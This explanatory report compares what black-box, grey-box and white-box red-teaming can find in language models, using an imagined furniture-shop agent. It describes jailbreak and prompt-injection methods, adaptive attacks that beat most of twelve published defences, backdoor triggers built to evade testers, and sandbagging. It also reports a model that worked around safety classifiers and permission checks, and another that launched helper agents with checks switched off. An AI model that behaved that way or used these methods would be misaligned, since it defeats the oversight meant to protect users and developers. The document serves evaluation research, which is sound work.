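# What black-box red-teaming of AI systems can and cannot find, compared with tool-using and white-box assessment

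## What can testers see and do at each level of access?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find its weaknesses before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and it came to artificial intelligence through computer security. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and notes that developers often take part. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people now wrongly apply the word to all kinds of AI testing, when red-teaming is only one phase of a broader process. The narrower sense is more useful because it distinguishes red-teaming, which searches for questions on which a system does badly, from benchmarking,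 which measures how well it does on a fixed set of questions.

Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), pick a token and repeat. Suppose an online furniture shop uses such a model as a customer service agent that answers questions, reads emails and return notes, looks up orders and issues refunds. The agent could have several quite different faults.

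A customer might jailbreak the agent by finding a wording that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger might write instructions into a return note, and the agent might follow them and refund the wrong account when it reads the note for the shop's staff. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by who works against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user.

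A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to notice. It is a rare phrase or circumstance that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Someone may have planted it by slipping doctored examples into the training data. The model may also have concealed abilities, because training meant to remove dangerous skills sometimes only suppresses them. A model can also perform below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might handle ordinary customer service for months without revealing the trigger or the suppressed skill.

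### The access levels

The flaws a tester can look for depend on the tester's level of access. The usual terms for these levels come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They took most of the terms from software security and added two of their own. With black-box access, testers choose inputs and see outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it computed for each token.

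White-box access is full access to the model. Testers can see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. With de facto white-box access, testers can do all of this through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access, which this report will call "contextual access", covers the model's training data, code, documentation and deployment details, as well as the developer's internal tests.

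Casper and colleagues list the methods that each level permits. In condensed form:

| Method | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search without gradients, attacks built on another model and tried on this one | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
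| Attacks guided by gradients, changes to activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Copying the weights | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Review of training data, methods and source code; tests designed to fill gaps in the developer's own | – | – | – | – | yes |

They give several reasons not to rely on black-box access. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers guess which ones matter, and jailbreaks and backdoors tend to involve inputs nobody suspected. Testers also cannot examine the system's components separately, so a filter that screens incoming messages and the model behind it look like one object from outside. Results depend on who wrote the questions, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its stated reasons often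 do not match the computation that produced the answer. A tester who finds a failure learns little about its cause, and the obvious repair, training on the bad example, may leave that cause in place.

With white-box access, testers can use gradients to guide an automated search towards inputs that cause failures, study the network's internals to locate the part responsible, and fine-tune the model to recover dormant skills. Contextual access gives more modest help by showing testers where to look first. For example, testers who know that the developer's own tests covered fraud but never data leaks can start with data leaks.

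Red-teaming tries to make a model misbehave and does not take its word for anything, so *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) is unfair to it in likening most black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. The argument of Casper and colleagues is largely about what is possible. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A tester with the weights can always ignore them and only prompt the model, so in principle more access cannot hurt. Whether testers find more flaws with it in the same week of work has to be tested. Casper and colleagues grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that human-written prompts are among the most effective attacks. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues still called gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable,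 and they generally recommended methods that work on the text directly.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use separate scales for access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed, which the older scheme only partly separated. They then combine the scales into three levels. AL1 gives testers black-box access and basic information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer or the business places ahead of every conversation) and a list of topics left out of the training data. AL2 adds token probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data and a detailed account of how the developer ran its internal tests. AL3 adds gradients, activations and the full internal reports.

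It is useful to distinguish between kinds of access because, of two testers who can only query a model, the one who has read the internal test results will ask better questions. Charnock and colleagues think that one kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, if a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question 0.3 per cent of the time, a tester who sees only replies needs hundreds of runs to notice, while one who sees token probabilities may be able to read the figure from a single run. But they doubt that the kinds are interchangeable, and say that some backdoors would be very hard to detect by querying even if the tester had the entire training dataset. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement.

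Authors also define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues class token probabilities as grey-box, but Nasr and colleagues have a category called "blackbox (with logits)" for testers who see the raw scores behind those probabilities, and a separate one for testers who see only the generated text. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, as black-box, and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" to mean access to logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but not the weights. A "black-box" result in one paper can therefore depend on information that black-box testers in another paper did not have.

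In this report, black-box access means that testers see only inputs and outputs. Access is grey-box if they can also see token probabilities, reasoning traces, logs or the source code of the application around the model. Fine-tuning is a white-box method, so an interface that lets testers fine-tune a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers gives them de facto white-box access, at least for that method. Access to training data, training code and internal test results is contextual.

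### Chat is narrower than black-box access

In conversational testing, the tester sends messages and reads replies. This is the narrowest form of black-box access, though writers often treat it as the only form. An API, which lets other software send requests to a model, may allow much more. The tester may be able to write the system prompt. Prefilling lets the tester write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. With text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format.

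In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them further not to confess. They then had an AI investigator look for the behaviours. Its basic tools let it do roughly what a person can do in a chat window, and also set the system prompt. Extra tools let it use prefilling and text completion, and have the model write the *user's* next message. They were included because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it in another role. These extra tools are still black-box methods because they don't require access to the model's internals, but they aren't available in an ordinary chat window.

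Rewinding a conversation is another such power. In Petri, a widely used program in which one AI model audits another, the auditor can normally return to an earlier point and try a different continuation, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes. A customer of the furniture shop cannot take back a message that made the agent suspicious.

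The developer also chooses what an API permits, and can change it. Documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains how to prefill a reply and warns that models without support for this return an error. Those models include Claude 4.6 and later, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a note from a maker of agent software. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, launched in June, returns an error if the user changes the settings that govern how randomly it picks tokens, and in August the company dropped its old text-completion interface from its Python software kit. Black-box access to a Claude model therefore allows less in late 2026 than it did two years earlier. Testers who describe their access only as "black-box" leave out which of these features they had.

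### Whose tools?

"Tool access" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In one, the tools belong to the system under test. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) defines such a system, often called an agent, as a language model that takes in its surroundings, plans several steps, calls outside tools or runs code, and updates its memory according to what happened. When the shop's agent fails, it can move money out of an account rather than just produce bad text, as a plain chatbot would.

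Research has so far focused much less on agents' actions than on their inputs. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. They found that 66 per cent dealt mainly with inputs, such as injections and jailbreaks, and 4.7 per cent mainly with actions, such as misuse of tools. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because an injection counts as an input problem even when it is meant to cause a harmful action.

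In the other meaning, the tester has the tools, such as a script that sends ten thousand messages overnight, a second model that invents prompts, or software for analysing activations. The investigator in *AuditBench* is a tool-equipped tester, but the models it questions have no tools. Conversely, a tester with only a keyboard can chat with an agent that controls a bank account. The tester's tools also don't determine the level of access. The overnight script needs only black-box access, while the activation software needs white-box or de facto white-box access.

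Petri blurs the distinction. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that Petri's auditor model simulates the target's entire environment, including the definitions of the target's tools and the responses they return. The target may "issue a refund" and receive a confirmation, but no payment system exists. The test therefore covers the target's decision to call the tool, but not what a real tool would have done next.

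### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose a red team works for a month and finds nothing serious. The team has tried only some of the inputs the system could receive. Other inputs could produce worse behaviour, and the team's results don't show how much worse. The worst behaviour found in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) state in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

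Testers cannot try every possible input. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Twenty tokens is only a short sentence, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings of that length. The usual estimate for the number of particles is about 10⁸⁰.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues re-tested two defences against prompt injection on a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The benchmark's fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the same defences succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

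Testers can draw a firmer conclusion if they make extra assumptions. If 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the shop's real traffic contain no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations would fail. This estimate is useful for honest customers but of very little use against an attacker, who does not choose messages at random.

White-box access can give testers better evidence that a model lacks a flaw, but not proof. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the person it talks to. A tester limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander. A tester with access to the activations could check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If no classifier could use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model would lack the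 information it needs to pander to their politics. But a tester can try only some classifiers, so failing to find that information doesn't prove it is absent, even though the search is better targeted. Che and colleagues take a different approach, borrowed from engineers who design buildings to hold several times their intended load. They tamper with the model's activations or weights, which is a harsher test than any input.

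### The furniture shop's agent, level by level

The imaginary agent has four flaws. It reveals other customers' addresses when a tester uses a certain style of role-play. It follows instructions written in return notes. It approves any refund if the order contains one odd phrase, because someone tampered with its fine-tuning data. The underlying model can also still write excellent fraudulent emails, because safety training only suppressed that skill.

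A tester who can only talk to the agent has a fair chance of finding the first flaw with patience, but has no access to the return notes. If the agent writes that it has refunded £300, the tester cannot tell whether any money moved. The tester will find the odd phrase only by luck.

Fuller black-box access helps most with the second flaw. The tester can now place dummy orders, file a return with an instruction in the note, and check whether a refund arrives in the test account. Where the API still allows prefilling, the tester can also use it to try to elicit the suppressed skill.

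With grey-box access, the tester can read the source code and might find that the £200 refund limit is only stated in the system prompt, with no code to enforce it. The logs would show attempted actions that never took effect, such as a £5,000 refund that the payment provider blocked. Token probabilities might show that the model was nearly as likely to comply with a request as to politely refuse it.

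With de facto or full white-box access, the tester can look for the last two flaws. They can fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the fraudulent emails come back, or run a gradient-guided search for inputs that make a refund more likely. The search could still miss the phrase. Someone with contextual access might find the phrase in an afternoon by reading the fine-tuning data, but could not tell from the data alone whether the doctored examples had affected the model.

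Dehghantanha and Homayoun examine a similar hypothetical case after the damage has occurred. A financial-advice agent begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm that deployed it can compare logs, prompts and tool calls and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reconstruct the cause with a substitute model, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the resulting conclusion as much less certain. The regulator's difficulty is plausible because a poisoned training set and a corrupted entry in the agent's reference database could produce exactly the same bad advice.

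## What can be found by talking to a model alone?

Conversational testing is mostly trial and error. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that many successful prompting attacks share. The tester proposes a message, scores the response, selects the attempts that came closest to working, and updates the approach before the next round. Suppose a tester wants the furniture shop's agent to reveal another customer's address. The agent flatly refuses a direct request. When the tester frames the same request as a scene in a play, the agent refuses again but confirms that the customer exists. The tester keeps the play, changes the characters and tries again. People, language models and optimisation programs can all run this loop.

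### Who or what writes the next message

Human experts reframe a request, adopt a role, disguise the sensitive part or approach it over several harmless-looking turns, and they can often guess from a refusal what triggered it. Nasr and colleagues draw comparisons with two older fields. In computer security, people still find most new attacks, with software as an aid. In image recognition, simple algorithms that make tiny changes to a picture broke defences far better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models were slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely outperformed them, although researchers had at first treated these models like image classifiers and expected algorithms to win again.

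Other methods replace the person with a second language model. In PAIR (2023), an attacker model reads the target's refusal and rewrites its prompt, while another model judges whether the latest reply contains the forbidden content. Such methods need little access to the target. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list 34 attack methods and class 28 as needing only queries to the target, though three of these also rely on a substitute model. They find that human-designed strategies tend to reuse a few patterns. Methods in which a language model writes the prompts can produce more than 100 variants for a single goal.

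Evolutionary search works on a population of prompts at once. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model receives a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new variants at a time. The program tries each variant on the target, and a critic model grades the result from 1 to 10. The best attempts go into a grid sorted by length and diversity, which holds only one attempt per cell so that a single successful formula cannot displace all the others.

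Reinforcement learning retrains the attacker itself. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker model without safety training. It had five tries per session and saw the target's response and a score after each. They ran 32 sessions for each task and adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring kinds of prompt more likely. Against one defence, the attacker's early prompts all failed. Midway through training, it found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence.

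The scoring step is easy to get wrong. A score that records only success or failure does not separate near misses from hopeless attempts, so the evolutionary search used a critic. But finer scores can also mislead. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score was little evidence of how well the defence worked. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their reported attacks by hand.

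Petri, the auditing program that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, starts from a situation and records how the model behaves, whereas a jailbreak search starts from a forbidden output and looks for any wording that produces it. A researcher writes a seed instruction of a sentence or a paragraph, such as "see whether a shop's agent lies about a late delivery to avoid paying a refund". An auditor model expands this into a scenario, writes the shop's system prompt and plays the customer, pressing harder or trying something else after each reply. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. Researchers can then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

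Automated behavioural audits mostly reveal tendencies. Anthropic ran one on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both models reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely to have finished a task. A jailbreak search would probably have missed these differences, because none of them requires an attack.

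### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues suspected that many published defences looked strong only because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. They chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had typically replayed a fixed list of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and ran it with a large amount of compute. In the reinforcement-learning runs, they also gave the attacker model the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent against most of the 12.

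| Defence | How it is meant to work | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | over 95% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
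| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injections | success in every case (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | 90–94% (search) |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a detector model from repeating a secret key | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
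| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method (search) |

These figures come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The search did far better than fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the two defences mentioned earlier. Success rose just as sharply on MetaSecAlign, from 2 to 96 per cent.

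Nasr and colleagues tried a standard fixed injection on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never worked. Their search then succeeded in 75 per cent of cases on the same model. A tester who had stopped after the fixed injection might have concluded that the model was safe, or that finding its flaws required access to its weights, when a better attack was enough. **A weak result from black-box testing may therefore reflect a weak or fixed attack rather than limited access.** Anyone comparing access levels has to use a strong black-box attack before attributing the difference to access to the weights.

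However, the experiments do not show what conversation alone can achieve. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probability the target assigned to the desired text, which is grey-box information, and the search against the separate detectors used their confidence scores. Against MELON, knowing how the defence worked raised the success rate from 76 to 95 per cent, though the attack itself still consisted of text. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, no wording could have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed.

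Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks the least reliable of the four kinds. A gradient shows how to adjust a continuous number, but text is made of separate tokens, so the program has to round each adjustment to a real token. A small change in wording can also shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. The experiments provide little evidence that gradient attacks are less reliable, because they tested them on only one defence, RPO, where the 96 per cent success rate was almost as high as that of reinforcement learning. Their judgement rests more on the computation these methods need and their record in earlier research.

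### People against the search program

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text, which the system placed in material that a simulated agent would read. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which gave them more information than an ordinary chat window would. The scoring favoured short attacks, which encouraged participants to keep refining prompts that already worked. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

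The search program and the human participants had 29 scenarios in common. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt a scenario and the program got one run. Compared more fairly, with individuals, the program did roughly as well as a strong participant. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

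The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on what researchers count. In the MELON challenge on GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, only 1.1 per cent of submissions worked, which makes the system look nearly secure, but it failed when results were counted by scenario. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may not work consistently when repeated, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

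Competitions can also produce large numbers of findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports 62,000 vulnerabilities from an agent red-teaming exercise it ran with the security company Gray Swan. This count does not measure how many different flaws need fixing.

### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the best evidence on how well current safeguards resist skilled testers. Its red team often looks for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time the team needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies,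 2025), a talk by the head of the red team, gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours for some models, six months apart. Despite this increase, the team had still broken every system it tested.

Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, not to more intelligent models. General capability explained less than a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks. Protection also varied by subject. Testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

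The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the AISI team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team tries its own ideas and also uses software that sends thousands of automated prompts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's test of GPT-5.5, which may be the same test. AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

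The OpenAI system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, allows a rough comparison between automated search and experts. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equal to one graphics processor running for 80 years. With the best jailbreak from this search, the model solved 10 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

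Besides letting the AISI testers talk to the model, however, OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its safety policy, immediate notice of which messages its classifiers (smaller models that screen the traffic) had flagged, and the reasoning of the model that makes the final blocking decision. An attacker with only the public product would probably need longer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about the same model family. In it, the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the testing, but an attacker could get such help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. GPT-5.6 Sol can pass this test and still fail against a government team with privileged information. The gap between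 the four models is the more useful result because FAR.AI tested them under identical conditions.

By September 2026, developers were reporting that some outside testers had failed to find serious jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that four private red-teaming firms, all with grey-box access, found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model competent enough to carry it out. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the safety policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Anthropic likewise reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Claude Fable 5.1, though this does not rule out less serious ones.

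Testers and developers do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. A developer that counts only universal jailbreaks with serious consequences will report far fewer than a tester who counts any forbidden answer. Times to a first jailbreak are comparable only if both sides use the same definition, subject and access.

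Grey-box information helps but is not always necessary. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes a fully automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest safeguards in commercial use. The only feedback the attack received was whether each attempt had been flagged.

### Which flaws come up in conversation

Testers are most likely to find a flaw by talking to a model if the bad behaviour is visible in the reply, happens often, and follows from requests that people would think of making. The shop agent giving out addresses during role-play is one example. Others are flattery, invented facts, inconsistent refusals and accepting anyone's claim to be the manager. Testers can find these without knowing anything about the network, and can show the developer a transcript that makes the problem obvious.

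The loop also depends on partial success. A refusal that leaks a detail gives the tester something to build on, and so does a filter that flags one message but lets a similar one through. The tester gets no such help in searching for the odd phrase that unlocks refunds at the furniture shop, because every wrong phrase produces normal behaviour. After a thousand failed attempts, the tester has ruled out a thousand phrases and is hardly any closer to the right one. The agent's suppressed skill at writing fraudulent emails is an intermediate case. A clever prompt may bring it out, but if the emails stay clumsy, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or is failing to show it.

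The tester's choice of harms and settings also biases the results, so honest testers could reach different verdicts on the same model. In Davies's figures, a team that tested only biological misuse would have concluded that a model could resist for hours, while a team that tested other harms would have finished in 10 minutes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in conversations of several turns. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

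Ready-made question sets introduce biases that the tester may not notice. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked several collections commonly used to test jailbreaks. In four of them, they had to remove or rewrite between 33 and 56 per cent of the prompts. Some were harmless, such as a question about remedies for high blood pressure. Others asked about a sensitive subject but had an acceptable answer. If a model would answer such a question without any attack, a tester may wrongly credit the attack for the answer.

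Old prompts can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. In the high-risk biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent of them and Astra refused 97.3 per cent. Astra is clearly better at resisting these attacks, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. But the set exaggerates the difference, because its prompts were aimed at Astra's predecessors. OpenAI also ran a harder test with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. This standard is severe, because a model that resists 99 per cent of independent attacks has only a 37 per cent chance of withstanding 100 in a row.

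Automated auditors also depend on what people thought to ask. Petri can turn a one-line seed into a long and inventive conversation, but somebody has to write the seed or instruct a model to write it, so a behaviour that nobody imagined will turn up only by accident. Anthropic found some of Mythos 5.1's stranger behaviour by monitoring its use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with those checks switched off. It did so to finish ordinary tasks that users had given it.

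## Can more questions make up for less access?

Suppose a model fails on a fraction ε of the inputs a tester samples from at random. The probability that m independent queries all miss the failure is (1 − ε)^m. A tester who accepts a risk η of missing it therefore needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries.

If the furniture shop's agent fails on 1 message in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 random messages has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 messages. A person typing one message a minute, eight hours a day, would need two months to send them, while a script might need a few nights. A model with the same failure rate that is used ten million times a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

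| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 random queries | Queries for a 95% chance | Failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 30 million | 1 |

The last column is the failure rate times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to calculate the expected number of failures from test results. It repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure, and the broadest counts gibberish as well as harm.

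Some failures are rare because few inputs cause them, and others because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so it occasionally answers a question it nearly always refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached 64 per cent, so a test with one reply per request would have missed both the risk and the difference between the models.

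The wording of a request also affects what testers find. Angell and colleagues estimated a 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one request about making people feel inferior because of their gender. They then had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of the request, and the estimate for the worst one was 1.5 in 1,000. Repeating the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have produced no harmful replies.

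The query formula assumes that attempts are independent and succeed at a fixed rate, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that adaptive attacks need not meet these assumptions. Averaging success rates across requests can also mislead. Suppose a jailbreak never works on one request and works 20 per cent of the time on another. The average rate is 10 per cent, which the formula converts to an 88 per cent chance of success within 20 attempts. But 20 attempts would almost always succeed on the second request and never on the first, so the true average is 49 per cent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such variation by assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

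A tester who learns from near misses can do better than these odds, as Nasr and colleagues did, but a flaw like the furniture shop's odd phrase produces no near misses.

### A condition that tests seldom meet

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies a model that behaves exactly like a safe one while a hidden condition is off. The condition is on for at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of real inputs, and δ may be much larger than ε. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow but whose owner lives where it snows. A model with a secret loyalty that affects its answers only on certain topics could also fit, as could a model that behaves well because it detects a test.

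Srivastava gives each reply a harm score from 0 to 1 and calls the average score in real use the deployment risk. L is the average score when the condition is on minus the average score when it is off. The unsafe model's deployment risk is therefore at least δL higher than the safe model's.

A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and must estimate the deployment risk. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the inputs turns the condition on, and the replies are the same as a safe model's. The tester then has to give the same estimate for both models, though their true risks are at least δL apart. If the two models are equally likely, the estimate will be on the wrong side of the midpoint at least half the time, with an error of at least δL/2. Multiplying these together, Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two models the tester's average error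 is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the condition is on for 1 test input in 10,000 but for 20 per cent of real inputs, and that L is 1. The true risks of the two models then differ by 0.2. After 1,000 queries the average error is at least 0.045, and after 30,000 this lower limit falls to 0.0025. More queries can thus overcome this barrier, provided the tester can run several times 1/ε. But a tester who has found the condition still does not know how often real users will meet it.

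An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier replies. To make this skill useless, Srivastava scatters the triggering inputs with a hash function, a rule that assigns each input a random-looking number. Every new question then has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, and m questions hit one with probability at most mε. For some model of this kind, the average error is at least

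(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound has ε where the passive one has δ, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare for real users as it is for testers. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.00002 instead of 0.045, so it doesn't prove that a clever, persistent tester would miss a harm that is common in use.

Srivastava's argument relies on a trapdoor one-way function from cryptography. Such a function, f, is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. The model receives inputs in two parts, x and π, and misbehaves only if f(π) = x. If each part is n bits long, a random test input meets this condition with probability 2^−n, or about 1 in 10³⁸ when n = 128. The operator of the deployed system holds the trapdoor and can compute a matching π for any x, so every real input can meet the condition (δ = 1). With any realistic amount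 of computing, a tester without the trapdoor can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe.

The proof requires that the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise, the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and have a working trigger. A white-box tester who located f in the weights could do this. Someone must also attach a matching code to each real input, which ordinary customers would never do by accident. The cryptographic case therefore involves an operator who sets out to deceive the tester, and, unlike the snow example, it is unlikely to arise by chance.

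### Is the white-box tester really better off?

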